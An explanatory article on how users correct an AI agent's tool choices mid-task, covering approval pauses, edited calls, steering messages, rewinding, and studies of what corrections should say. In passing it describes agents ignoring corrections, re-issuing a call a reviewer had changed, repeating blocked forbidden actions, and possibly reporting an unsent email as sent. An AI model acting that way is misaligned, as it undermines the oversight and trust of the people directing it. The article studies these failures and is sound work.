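# Correcting an AI agent's tool choice mid-task: how it is done and whether the model changes its plan and reasoning

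## How an agent chooses tools and what a user's correction can change

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step. A tool is any operation that a program can run for the model, such as a web search, a database query, a shell command or an outgoing email. Many agent products show each tool call as it happens, so a user often notices a wrong choice while the agent is still working and tells it to do something else. This correction may change only the agent's next call, or it may also change what the agent does with results it already has or how it picks tools later, in cases the user never mentioned.

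### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model produces text and, when it needs something from outside, a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness is the program that runs the tool calls, shows them to the user and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, stresses that the model never runs anything itself. Claude sees a tool's description and, after a call, the result the harness sends back, but not the tool's code. A model choosing between a web search and a database query therefore relies on their descriptions and everything else it has read.

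An agent works from a transcript, which contains the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's messages, and the agent's earlier calls with their results. At each step the harness sends the transcript to the model. The model may first write reasoning text to work out what to do. It then responds with ordinary text, one or more tool calls, or both. The harness runs the calls, adds the results to the end of the transcript and sends the longer version back. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool, and that reply is its answer to the user. Anthropic's guide to the loop inside Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, then reads the two files involved. It edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass.

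*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes the same cycle in Codex, the company's coding agent. After a tool call, the next request to the model repeats the whole previous request and adds the reasoning, the call and the call's output at the end. The harness may do this hundreds of times within one turn, which runs from a user's message to the agent's closing reply. The plan can also be added this way, because Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a list of steps. If the model does not use such a tool, the plan exists only in the reasoning text or is not written down at all.

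Only the transcript carries over from one step to the next. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change while it works on a task, and each request starts afresh. Codex sends the full history every time to keep its requests "fully stateless", as Bolin puts it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same rule for Claude and adds that developers may put replies into the history that Claude never wrote. The model continues from these replies just as it would from its own. Anthropic has recently begun testing an arrangement in which its servers store the conversation and developers send only the new messages, but the model still has only the transcript to work from.

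A correction can therefore affect a task in progress only by entering the transcript, which the model reads at its next step. A user can object when the harness pauses for approval of a proposed call, or send a steering message while the agent is working. When the harness blocks a call outright, the model also receives that information through the transcript. Anthropic explains that Claude gets a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and that it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

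The effect of a user's correction is limited because it is added to the end of the transcript and removes nothing that came before. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram and then complains that it lacks the bike shed, and Codex adds the complaint below the earlier exchange. Appending saves money, because a provider can reuse its earlier computation only when the new request begins with an exact copy of the old one. When the model reads the correction, its input therefore still includes the mistaken call, the reasoning that led to it and the results it returned.

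The newest Claude models make it harder for a harness to remove an agent's bad steps from the conversation history. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 fails if the developer has altered anything that came before a piece of the model's reasoning. The developer can ask the interface to drop the affected reasoning instead, but the model then continues without seeing why it took its earlier steps. Anthropic made the change for a reason unrelated to corrections, which was to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models.

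Each entry also has a role that affects how much weight the model gives it. Bolin lists the roles in falling order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. A user's correction therefore ranks below the developer's instructions, such as an instruction to prefer web search. Even a correction that worked can be lost later in a long task. When a transcript nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive.

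The reasoning text may not show why an agent chose a tool, though users tend to assume it does. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers never receive Claude's raw reasoning. They receive a summary by a different model or, by default on the newest models, an empty field. The full reasoning goes back to Claude in encrypted form with each tool result, so the model can build on a passage that the user cannot inspect. Some tool calls also have no reasoning written just before them. *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, also from Anthropic, gives the example of a user asking for the revenue from 150 units at $50 and how it compares with average monthly revenue. In one setting, Claude reasons again after each tool result. In the other, it reasons once at the start, then calls a calculator and queries a database without reasoning in between, so a user who wants to know why it queried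 the database at that moment will find no explanation there.

### Action change, plan change and reasoning change

Suppose a company's agent has four tools, which are web search, email, and query tools for the finance database and the personnel system. A manager asks it to report last quarter's revenue by region, compare it with the quarter before and email a summary to colleagues. The agent calls web search and finds a press article with regional figures for both quarters. The manager sees this on screen and types "use the finance database, not web search".

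By the time the manager corrects the choice, the figures may already be in the transcript. If the agent runs on Claude and uses Anthropic's web search, the searches take place on Anthropic's servers. One request from the harness can trigger several searches, and the harness usually receives notice of a search only once its results are in.

The agent follows the correction on its next call, which goes to the finance database. This is an action change, the easiest effect to see and the minimum the manager wanted. Suppose the agent queries the database only for last quarter's revenue and takes the previous quarter's from the press article, because those numbers are already in the transcript and nobody has called them wrong. If the database has the northern region at 4.2 million last quarter and 4.4 million the quarter before, but the article gave 4.0 million for the earlier quarter, the summary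 will show 5% growth in a region where revenue fell by almost 5%. The agent obeyed the correction, but the comparison is worse than if it had used the article throughout, because the two quarters' figures now come from different sources.

In a plan change, the agent also revises the earlier results and later steps that depended on the corrected choice. Here it discards the web figures, fetches the second quarter from the database too, redoes the comparison and names the database as its source in the email. If the email had already gone out, a proper plan change would include a second email with the right numbers, because the agent could not take back the first. Irreversible actions like this seem to be uncommon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify about a million tool calls by the company's customers' agents and classed 0.8% as irreversible,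 giving an email to a customer as an example.

Suppose the revenue report is flawless, but when the manager later asks for headcount by region, the agent searches the web and returns an estimate from a business directory. The agent fully changed its plan for the revenue report but did not change its reasoning. A reasoning change means that the agent adopts the reason behind the correction, so that it chooses the right tool in new cases the user did not mention. Here, it would have used the personnel system.

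The right tool depends on why the manager made the correction, which the manager never explained. Perhaps press figures are often out of date, or the summary has to match the audited accounts, or the manager does not want searches about the company's results passing through an outside service. For any of these reasons, the agent should look up headcount in an internal system, but the reasons lead to different choices in other cases. A press release from that morning would satisfy a manager who worried about stale numbers but not one who needed the audited accounts. For most of these reasons, the agent should still use web search to find a competitor's revenue, since the finance database does not hold it. An agent that gives up web search altogether has therefore understood the correction no better than one that ignores it.

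An agent can make some of the three kinds of change without the others. It can correctly explain that internal records are a better source than press reports for the company's own figures, and get headcount directly from the personnel system, but still leave one number from the article in the revenue table. It can also thank the manager for the correction and then run another web search anyway.

### How often users correct agents, and why

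The largest public record of such corrections is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The sessions come from public code repositories whose owners had switched on a logging tool. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent while it was working in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in another 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

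Baumann and colleagues sorted the pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the approach. For example, one developer pointed out that the agent had overlooked a field in a programming interface. In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work, and in a failure report, the user tells the agent that its output does not run. None of these categories isolates tool choice. A failure report may concern an ordinary bug, and corrections include cases where users changed their minds about what they wanted. The share of prompts that correct a wrong tool must therefore be well below half, though the published figures do not allow an estimate. One of the interruptions resembles the revenue example. A developer asked the agent to update a README file, the agent began running installation commands in the shell, and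 the developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

The interruptions also cluster at the end of Claude Code's planning mode, which it leaves by calling a special tool when the plan is ready. That tool accounts for 0.1% of all calls in the dataset but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Many users seem to read the plan and object before the agent has acted on it, when a choice of tool is easiest to correct because no results yet depend on it.

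The pushback figure is less precise than its decimal point suggests. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned the labels. In a test on 100 prompts, it matched human labels 67% of the time across all four options (three kinds of pushback and "none") and 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback at all. Two human annotators working separately agreed on that simpler question for 85 of 90 prompts. Baumann and colleagues tested a stronger model, which scored 83%, but rejected it because of its cost. They also told the labeller to lean towards pushback in doubtful cases where the prompt contained words such as "wrong" or "undo", which may raise the rate. The people in the sample are early adopters of a new tool who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. The sample excludes sessions that a user gave up on and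 never committed.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found interruption rates of the same order. People with around 10 sessions of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. But the experienced users also let it run without approving each call more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with roughly 20% among newcomers. They watch and step in when something looks wrong. With this style of supervision, the manager with the revenue report may notice a wrong query only after several later steps have relied on its results, whereas approving every call would let them refuse the query before it runs.

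The two sources disagree about clarifying questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that the difference grew as tasks got harder. Baumann and colleagues found fewer questions than interruptions and remarked on the gap. Anthropic used 500,000 sessions from across all its interactive users in late 2025 and early 2026, while SWE-chat covers a self-selected group from January to September 2026. The difference in users or in dates could explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown which does.

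Users interrupt agents for many reasons besides a wrong tool choice. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% they wanted to change the requirements.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied the question outside programming. They recorded 400 runs in which 20 people each used a browser agent for 20 web tasks, half assigned and half chosen by the participant. On the assigned tasks, participants took an average of 1.6 of every 8.7 steps themselves. Their interventions differed from the manager's message because they mostly paused the agent and did the clicking themselves. Some soon handed control back. Others, whom Guo and colleagues call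 the takeover group, stepped in late and tended to finish the task alone, so the agent had little chance to show whether it had changed course.

Participants gave three kinds of reasons for intervening. Some interventions corrected errors, such as when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, or repeated an invalid action until someone stopped it. Others helped the agent with page elements it handled poorly, such as drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs, or stopped it early for fear of a mistake that participants could not undo. The rest concerned preferences. Sometimes the agent had overlooked a condition in the request, such as that the shoes should cost under $100. Other times the request did not include the condition. For example, participants who asked for toothpaste often did not think to name a brand until they saw the agent heading for the wrong one.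 The manager's correction may well be of this last kind, since the request for a revenue report did not include a source and the manager stated a preference for the finance database only when a web search appeared on the screen.

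## Getting a correction to the agent: pauses, edits, mid-turn messages and rewinding

When the manager sees a web search on the screen and types "use the finance database, not web search", the harness determines how that correction is handled. Some harnesses pause a tool call until a person approves or rejects it, and some also let the person edit the call first. Others accept a message while the agent keeps working, or return the agent to a step before the mistake. The later a correction arrives, the more the agent has already done. A harness can delete steps from the transcript, but this doesn't undo their outside effects, such as a sent email.

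### Approval pauses

An approval pause catches a wrong call before it runs, so it leaves the least to repair. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes one for agents built with its open-source library. The developer lists the tools that need a person's decision, and any other tool runs without review. In the guide's example, the agent reads data freely but has to wait before it writes a file or runs a database command. A web search changes nothing and looks safe, so a developer who lists only the tools that could do damage will leave it out, and the manager will never get a chance to stop it.

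The run pauses after the model replies and before the tools run. LangChain's component checks each call in the reply against the developer's list to see whether it needs review. If one does, the component stops the run and gives the application the tool's name and arguments to show to a person. That person can approve, edit or reject the call or, for a few special tools, answer it. The component then runs the approved and edited calls, writes a message in place of each rejected call's result, and the loop continues.

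When a person rejects a tool call, the model receives an error message in place of the result. The message names the tool, says that the user rejected the call and includes the person's reason, if there was one. If the person gives no reason, LangChain inserts a default text saying that the tool did not run and that the model should not retry the same call unless the user asks. For tools that change something, LangChain advises developers to write their own text and to make clear whether the agent should drop the action, ask a question or try something safer.

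LangChain's "respond" option, which lets a person answer a tool call, is meant for tools that ask the user a question. For example, when an agent calls an "ask user" tool to find out which colour to use and the person types "Blue", the model receives "Blue" as the tool's successful result. If the manager uses the same option on the outgoing email and types "not yet, check the figures first", the model receives that text as the output of an email tool that worked. It may then treat the email as sent and tell the manager that the colleagues have their summary. LangChain therefore warns developers not to use "respond" to deny a call.

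A pause can last for hours, so the harness has to save the run. LangChain requires the developer to set up storage and give each conversation an identifier, which the application must supply again to resume the run. Storing the run in memory is enough for testing, but a real product needs a database. In LangChain, the step containing the pause restarts from its beginning when the run resumes, so any code before the pause runs twice. If that code sends the manager a message asking for a decision, the manager gets a second message after deciding.

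The same repetition is more dangerous when a rule decides which calls pause. A developer can attach such a rule to a tool, for example so that a person reviews any database command other than a plain read. LangChain runs the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires a pause, the tool runs and the person's answer, even a rejection, has no effect.

Suppose the company pauses web searches only while the finance database is online, because the agent has no better source when it is down. The agent proposes a search at 10:00, the database goes offline at 10:15, and the manager rejects the search at 10:20. The rule no longer calls for a pause, so the search runs despite the rejection and the manager gets press figures. A rule based only on the call's arguments avoids this, because they don't change while the agent waits.

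By default, LangChain pauses once for each model reply and lists all the calls that need review. The application must return the decisions in the same order, because LangChain matches them by position. In the newer per-call mode, each call has its own pause and identifier. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

Per-call mode also lets calls that need no review run without waiting for the ones that do. In the guide's example, the model asks in one reply to read some data, write a file and delete old orders. The read runs at once while the other two calls wait for a person. If several pauses are answered together and one answer is invalid, the tools behind the others can run while their pauses still appear open. Answering those pauses again runs the tools twice, so an email, for example, would be sent twice. LangChain advises developers to check the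 answers beforehand or send them one at a time.

Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes a smaller set of choices for the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude. When Claude tries to use a tool that hasn't been approved in advance, the harness calls a function written by the developer and waits for it to return "allow" or "deny". An "allow" can include changed arguments. A "deny" includes a message, which Claude reads and may use to adjust its approach. In one example, Claude tries to delete files and receives a denial with a message that the user would rather compress them into an archive.

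A simple interface can easily lose the correction at this point. The guide's sample program prints the proposed call, asks for "y" or "n", and treats any answer except "y" as a denial, with the fixed message "User denied this action". If a manager types "use the finance database" at that prompt, the search stops, but Claude never receives the sentence. Anthropic suggests that real products offer more than this. An easy fix is to send what the user typed as the denial message.

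The wait has no time limit. Anthropic also offers a way to defer the decision, so that the program can shut down and resume the saved session later. The developer's function does not run on calls that an existing rule or a permissive mode has already allowed. Checking those calls requires a separate hook that runs before every tool use. In Anthropic's harness, neither the function nor the hook can block a search that runs on the model provider's servers, as Anthropic's own web search does.

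### Edited calls

The quickest way to correct a wrong tool choice seems to be editing the call before it runs, so a manager could replace a web search with a database query and let the agent carry on. LangChain's default mode allows this, because an edit there includes the tool's name as well as its arguments. According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware* reference page, an edit in per-call mode can't change the tool, so the manager has to reject the search and name the database in the reason. The Claude Agent SDK has the same limit, because its "allow" response accepts new arguments but not a different tool. Once per-call mode becomes LangChain's default, rejection will be the normal way to correct a wrong tool in both.

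Edits are better suited to calls with the right tool but the wrong arguments. In per-call mode, LangChain checks most edits against the tool's argument types before accepting them. If an edit leaves out a required argument, LangChain returns an error and the person can fix the edit. It ignores arguments that the tool does not have, so if a manager adds "source: audited accounts" to a call to a query tool with no source setting, the call runs as if nothing had changed.

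The products differ in whether they tell the model about the edit. In May 2026, Anthropic's guide for the Claude Agent SDK said that Claude sees the result of an edited call but "isn't told you changed anything". Anthropic's Chinese translation, *处理批准和用户输入*, had the same sentence in July 2026. The English version from November 2026 still lists approval with changes as a possible response. Anthropic recommends this response for cleaning up arguments, adding constraints and limiting what a call can reach.

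After a silent edit, the transcript still contains the model's original call and the reasoning behind it, followed by the result of a different call. Suppose the agent queries the finance database for April to June, but the manager knows that the company's last quarter ran from February to April, so she changes the dates and approves the call. The model receives regional totals and, unless the rows show the dates, will label them April to June in the email. It will also request January to March as the previous quarter. If nobody edits that call, the summary will compare February to April with January to March, which overlap.

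The guide's own example has a similar weakness. It rewrites Claude's shell commands so that anything aimed at the temporary folder goes to a protected subfolder, but it doesn't change calls to other tools. If Claude creates a file with a shell command and then opens it with its separate file-reading tool, it will look in the original folder and find nothing. Silently limiting the number of rows is similarly risky, because the model may mistake the first hundred customers for the full list.

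LangChain, by contrast, adds a note before the tool's result to tell the model that a human reviewer replaced the call on purpose, that the call in the model's own message is not the one that ran, and which tool and arguments the harness used instead. The note also includes the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call". Developers can reword the note or switch it off. In the JavaScript version of the library, LangChain documents the note only for per-call mode, so it may not appear in the default mode.

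The instruction not to repeat the call fits a problem that the user lesong36 had reported a year earlier, in November 2025, in *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*. In the reported test, an agent running on GPT-5-nano had to send an email with the subject "Test" and the body "Hello". The reviewer changed both at the pause, and the edited email went out. The agent then proposed the original email again, which triggered a second pause for review.

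The printed transcript suggests why. The harness had replaced the call in the model's message with the edited version, but the user's request for "Test" and "Hello" was still there. The model's context therefore contained a request for one email and a record of having sent a different one, so sending the requested email was a sensible response. The reviewer had also attached a message asking the agent to drop the original call, but that message is not in the transcript. This was a single run on a small, now old model, before the announcement existed, so it shows one way edits can fail but not how often they do.

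LangChain still warns that large changes to the arguments may make the model reconsider its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected. The user's original request remains in the transcript, so the further an edit departs from it, the more unfinished the task looks to the model. The announcement helps only partly, because it doesn't give the reason for the edit. In per-call mode, an edit has no field for a reason, and the developer writes one note in advance for all edits. A manager who changes the dates and wants the agent to use the company's own quarters from then on has to say so in a separate message.

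### Steering messages

Pauses and edits require someone to be present when the agent proposes a call. Many people would rather let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong, as experienced users of Claude Code tend to do. They usually correct the agent with a steering message. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes how this works for the GPT-6 models. GPT-5.6 and earlier models do not support mid-turn steering.

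The application keeps a connection open to OpenAI's servers. When the model begins a response, the server sends the response's identifier, and from then on the application can send a user's message that refers to it. If the server takes the message, it replies with an "accepted" event, which means the message is queued but the model has not yet acted on it. The server lets the model finish the piece of output it is writing and waits for any tools already running on OpenAI's side, then starts a new response that includes the message. If the message cut the old response short, that response ends as "incomplete", with the reason "steered". If the application tells the manager "correction received" at the accepted event, the message has been delivered, but the agent may still be following its old course.

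A "pending" event follows when the model has called a tool that the application runs itself. The user's message stays in the queue because the model needs the tool's result before it can continue, and the event lists the results or approvals that are still missing. Once the application returns them, the server places the user's message before the tool result. After the manager's correction, the model would read its own search call, then "use the finance database, not web search", and then the press article, with nothing to mark the article's figures as unwanted. The application can add another user message after the result in the same request, which would be a good place to ask the agent to disregard the article.

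A "failed" event means the server has not applied the message and will not apply it later. The event includes the original text and an error, so the application can show the manager that the correction did not get through. The cause may be a wrong format, a model that does not support steering, a response that is no longer available or too many messages already waiting. A message can also fail after it has been accepted, in which case OpenAI uses the same identifier for both events.

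Queued messages last only as long as the connection, so if it drops, the manager's correction may disappear even after the screen has shown it as accepted. OpenAI advises developers to keep their own record of sent messages and compare it with the conversation's history before resending any, because the model might otherwise receive the same correction twice.

According to OpenAI, steering does not change output that the application has already received, undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have started, so a search or email already under way will still go through. If the application has received a call but not started it, it could still hold the call back and return a refusal as the result, along with the steering message. Limits on length and tool calls apply to each response separately, so an agent limited to ten calls per response can make ten more after every correction that starts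 a new response.

Codex has a simpler version, described in OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, which documents the interface between Codex and programs such as its code editor extension. A steering request adds the user's text to the turn in progress. The request must name that turn and fails if the turn is no longer active, so a late correction returns an error instead of ending up in a different task. The request cannot change settings such as the model, the working folder or the sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can reach. A user can therefore ask Codex mid-turn to stay off the network but cannot enforce this with the same message. To enforce it, the user has to interrupt Codex, which ends the turn, and start a new turn with stricter settings.

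The Claude Agent SDK uses streaming input to accept messages during a run. Anthropic recommends it for a complete change of direction, because the new instruction bypasses the tool request that is waiting for a decision. The manager's correction changes only the source and not the task, so denying the tool request with a message would be enough.

### Rewinding

A steering message leaves the mistaken search and everything that followed from it in the transcript, while rewinding removes them. Codex offers two ways to rewind. A fork copies the stored conversation into a new one, where the user can take a different direction without changing the original. A rollback drops a chosen number of the latest turns from what the model reads and records the rollback in the saved log.

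A turn is a large unit to roll back. Suppose the agent looked up the list of regions in the personnel system, searched the web, compared the quarters and sent the email, all in one turn. Rolling back that turn also removes the useful lookup and the manager's request, which the manager then has to retype.

OpenAI describes the rollback as a change to the conversation, and files and emails exist outside it. After a rollback, the agent has no record of what it did in the dropped turns, but the effects may remain. If it emailed a summary in one of those turns, it may well send another.

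With the newest Claude models, cutting off the end of a transcript should cause less trouble than removing a step from the middle. Removing only the web search would change the text before all the later reasoning, and Claude Fable 5.2 does not accept such a change. If the harness removes the search and everything after it, the text before the remaining reasoning stays the same.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) worked on a way to return to a single step of an agent's run. They first interviewed 12 people with over a year's experience of coding agents, eight of them software engineers. The interviewees found the existing ways of correcting an agent too coarse. If they let it continue, the error could spread, and if they restarted it, they lost work that was already right. Yan and colleagues then built VibeTrace, an interface on top of the open-source coding agent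 OpenCode. It shows the run as a chain of actions, such as reading a file or running a command, that grows as the agent works. The size and opacity of each symbol show how long the action took and how much text the model processed, and failed actions appear in red. The user can point at an action to see its arguments and output.

VibeTrace lets users rewind with a "redirect". The user picks any earlier action, and the agent continues from there along a new branch, keeping all the steps before that point. The screen shows the abandoned branch next to the new one so the user can compare them. Users can also comment on part of a run or give feedback on the finished result. Both mainly collect lessons for later tasks, and a comment does not change the run in progress.

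To use a redirect, the user first has to find the step that went wrong, which can be hard when a long run has one bad search among dozens of harmless steps. Yan and colleagues tested whether VibeTrace's display helps by asking twenty people with experience of coding agents questions about agents' runs. With VibeTrace, their answers were 95% correct and took 44.0 seconds on average, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with OpenCode's ordinary log. The study did not measure whether agents do better work after a redirect than after an ordinary message.

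### The revenue report on three timelines

Suppose the company's own harness runs the web searches, and nobody intervenes. The manager asks for the report at 10:00. At 10:01 the agent calls web search, which soon returns the press article with regional figures for both quarters. By 10:03 the agent has written the comparison, and at 10:04 it emails the summary to the colleagues.

With an approval pause on web search, the run stops at 10:01, before the search runs. The manager rejects the call with the reason "use the finance database, not web search". The model's transcript now contains the request, its search call and the rejection, but no press figures, so the agent cannot mix them with the database's numbers. But the run cannot continue until somebody answers. If the manager is in a meeting until 10:40, the agent waits until then, and the colleagues get the summary at about 10:45.

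With steering, the manager types the same sentence at 10:01, while the model is still writing its search call. The server accepts and queues the message. The harness runs the search and returns the article, and the model reads the correction with the article right below it. At 10:02 it queries the finance database for last quarter's revenue. For the quarter before, it can either run a second query or take the figure from the article. Using the article would mix the two sources and again make the northern region's fall in revenue look like growth. If the manager had typed the sentence at 10:04, with the email tool already running, the email would still have gone out, and the correction could at most have led to a second email.

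With rewinding, the manager can act even later. At 10:10 the manager reads the summary, notices that it cites a press article, and uses an interface like VibeTrace's to go back to the step before the search. The agent continues from there with the instruction to use the finance database. The article is no longer in its transcript, so it queries the database for both quarters and emails a correct summary at 10:13. The colleagues now have two summaries with different numbers, and the second does not mention the first because the agent has no record of sending it. The manager needs to mention the first email in the instruction, for example by writing that it used press figures and that the new one should replace it.

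The table sets out the main options. The entries on what remains done assume that the harness does nothing beyond the mechanism itself.

| Way in | When it takes effect | What the model reads next | What stays done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection at an approval pause | Before the call runs | Its own call, then a refusal in place of the result, with the person's reason if there is one | All earlier steps, and in per-call mode any calls from the same reply that needed no review |
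| "Respond" at an approval pause (LangChain) | Before the call runs | The person's text as a successful result, so a denied action looks complete | The same as for a rejection |
| Announced edit (LangChain) | When the changed call runs | Its own call, a note with the call that ran instead, and the result | All earlier steps and the effects of the changed call |
| Silent edit (Anthropic, May 2026) | When the changed call runs | Its own call, followed by the result of a different one | All earlier steps and the effects of the changed call |
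| Steering message to GPT-6 models (OpenAI) | After the current piece of output and any running OpenAI tools, or once the application returns the results it owes | Everything so far plus the message, which stands above any tool result the server was waiting for | Everything already sent, run or started |
| Rollback in Codex (OpenAI) | On request, in whole turns | The conversation without the dropped turns | Emails and other outside effects of the dropped turns, of which the model has no record |
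| Redirect in VibeTrace (Yan and colleagues) | On request, from any earlier action | The steps before that action and the new instruction | Emails and other outside effects of the abandoned branch |

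## What to put in the correction: refusals, reasons and named alternatives

If the harness pauses the web search before it runs and lets the manager type a reply, the manager can refuse without comment, explain what is wrong with press figures, name the right tool, or set a rule for the rest of the report. The agent has to work out different things in each case.

| Content | What the manager types | What the agent still has to work out |
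|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "No." | Whether the manager objects to the source, the search terms or the whole report |
| Reason | "The figures have to match our audited accounts." | Which of its tools holds audited figures |
| Named alternative | "Use the finance database." | Whether this also covers the previous quarter, and why |
| Instruction for the rest of the task | "Take every company figure in this report from the finance database." | What to do if the database lacks a figure |

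The closest experiments each compare only some of these kinds of content. In most of them, a program or tool sends the message instead of a person, which may change how much the message affects the model.

### Refusing with and without a reason

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared denials with and without an explanation. LeanGuard is a program that checks every call an agent proposes against a formal version of a company's policy and blocks the calls that break it. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 customer service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, with a simulated customer. In one version, a blocked agent learned only that its call had not run. In the other, the message also included the rule that the call broke and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

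With the fuller message, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents tried each blocked action about 1.4 times instead of 1.6 and proposed fewer forbidden actions. They met the missing requirement and then carried out the action for 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, but a gap at least that large would occur about 13% of the time even if the fuller message made no difference (p = 0.13).

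Many of the blocked actions should never have gone ahead, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, so a recovery rate below 10% is not as poor as it looks. The largest model solved 71.2% of tasks with the fuller message and 75.9% with bare denials. But of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare denials, 35 involved no denial in the fuller-message version, so the message cannot have caused those 35 failures. Each model tried each task only once per version, and chance can easily move such scores by a few points.

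The fall in blocked calls is the most useful result for the manager, who has to answer another pause each time the agent repeats the search. The recovery figure matters less, because the manager wants the agent to replace the search, not get permission for it. The experiment also can't show which part of the message helped, because the hint could contain both the reason and the next step.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested these parts separately in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, although they used chat answers rather than tool calls. They took answers to hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had a model plant an error in each. In one example, a command that deletes inactive accounts loses its condition, so it would delete every account. The same model then played the user and wrote feedback at three levels, which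 for this command might be "delete only the inactive accounts", "this deletes every account" and "that's wrong". Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revised the answers, and a stronger model judged whether the error was gone.

| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
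| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Both models did better as the feedback became more specific, and the smaller one gained most from being told the fix. But Gemini could find most of the errors unaided, because they were errors of fact or logic. An agent can't find out by checking its work that its manager prefers the finance database. In that case, a bare "no" probably helps less than it did in this experiment, and naming the tool to use probably helps more.

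Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested 1,000 cases from recorded conversations with real users. Gemini resolved 89% of the complaints with the user's feedback and 70% without it, while Qwen resolved 53% with it and 26% without. This evidence is weaker because the judge checked whether the new answer did what the user had asked, which a model without the feedback could only guess. The judge also agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Before the test, a model filtered out complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as a wish for a vegan recipe, and the manager's choice of source is partly a preference of this kind.

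### Naming the next tool

A named alternative helps most when the agent has no other way to find out what to do. Xu and Wu (2026) showed this in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, which tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. They replayed tasks that need several tool calls, made one call fail and varied the text that the model received in place of the result. The agents had only the tools that came with the task, and no terminal or browser. An agent counted as recovered if it ended its turn with every service in the right state. The table gives the average recovery rate for three of the seven kinds of failure.

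| Why the call failed | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and the tool to call | Cause and a step the agent can't take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The login had expired | 61% | 82% | 84% | 45% |
| The session lacked a permission | 0% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| The service had reached its rate limit | 59% | 5% | 88% | 8% |

In another kind of failure, the call went to the wrong tool, for example one that lists files instead of one that creates them. Agents recovered in 80% to 82% of these trials whatever the message, even if it was only "Operation failed." Trying to create a file with a listing tool is plainly a mistake, but a web search for revenue looks reasonable, and nothing in the search call shows that the manager wants a different source. The manager's correction is closer to a missing permission, where the agent can learn what to do only from the message.

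The rate limit results show that a reason on its own can do harm. Nearly all agents stopped when they learned about the limit, although the service would have accepted the same call again immediately. When they saw only "Operation failed.", more than half completed the task. If the manager rejects the search with "we're over our search budget this month", the agent may likewise hand back an unfinished report. Adding "use the finance database instead" gives it a way to continue.

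The alternative also has to be something the agent can do. For the expired logins, one message ended with a terminal command, "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", which the agents could not run. GPT-6 Astra recovered in 75% of trials when the message gave only the cause and in 6% when it also included the command. It usually left the repair to the user, although its tool list included a login tool. GPT-5.5, the oldest model in the test, fell only from 76% to 58%. Xu and Wu link the difference to the developers' descriptions of their newest models as taking written instructions more literally.

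The manager could make the same mistake by writing "get it from the finance portal" to an agent that cannot open the portal but has a query tool for the same database. It is safer to use the tool's name as it appears on the screen. Being specific also helped with the missing permission. The message "Please re-authorize to continue." led to recovery in 28% of trials, while a message naming the login tool led to recovery in 53%.

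These messages came from tools, not users. But the reason for a denial also reaches the model where it expects the tool's result, so the findings should apply better to a rejection at an approval pause than to a steering message. The models behind these findings are also recent and strong, unlike those in the LeanGuard test.

*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that corrects coding agents in much the way the manager does. An observer, itself a language model, reads the agent's transcript at fixed intervals and adds guidance when the agent goes wrong. In one run, a user had asked for a code review with a tool called review_code in its thorough mode, but the agent began to collect and read the changes itself. The observer added a message naming the right tool and setting, and the agent acknowledged it, ran the tool and finished the task.

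A judging model counted an agent as recovered if, after the observer stepped in, it made progress over the next 15 steps without showing the same problem. By that measure, 90.9% of agents recovered in the 5,194 runs where the observer stepped in once, and 79.1% recovered in the 5,360 runs where it stepped in several times. For agents that had departed from the user's request, as in the code review, the rates were 87.8% and 78.5%.

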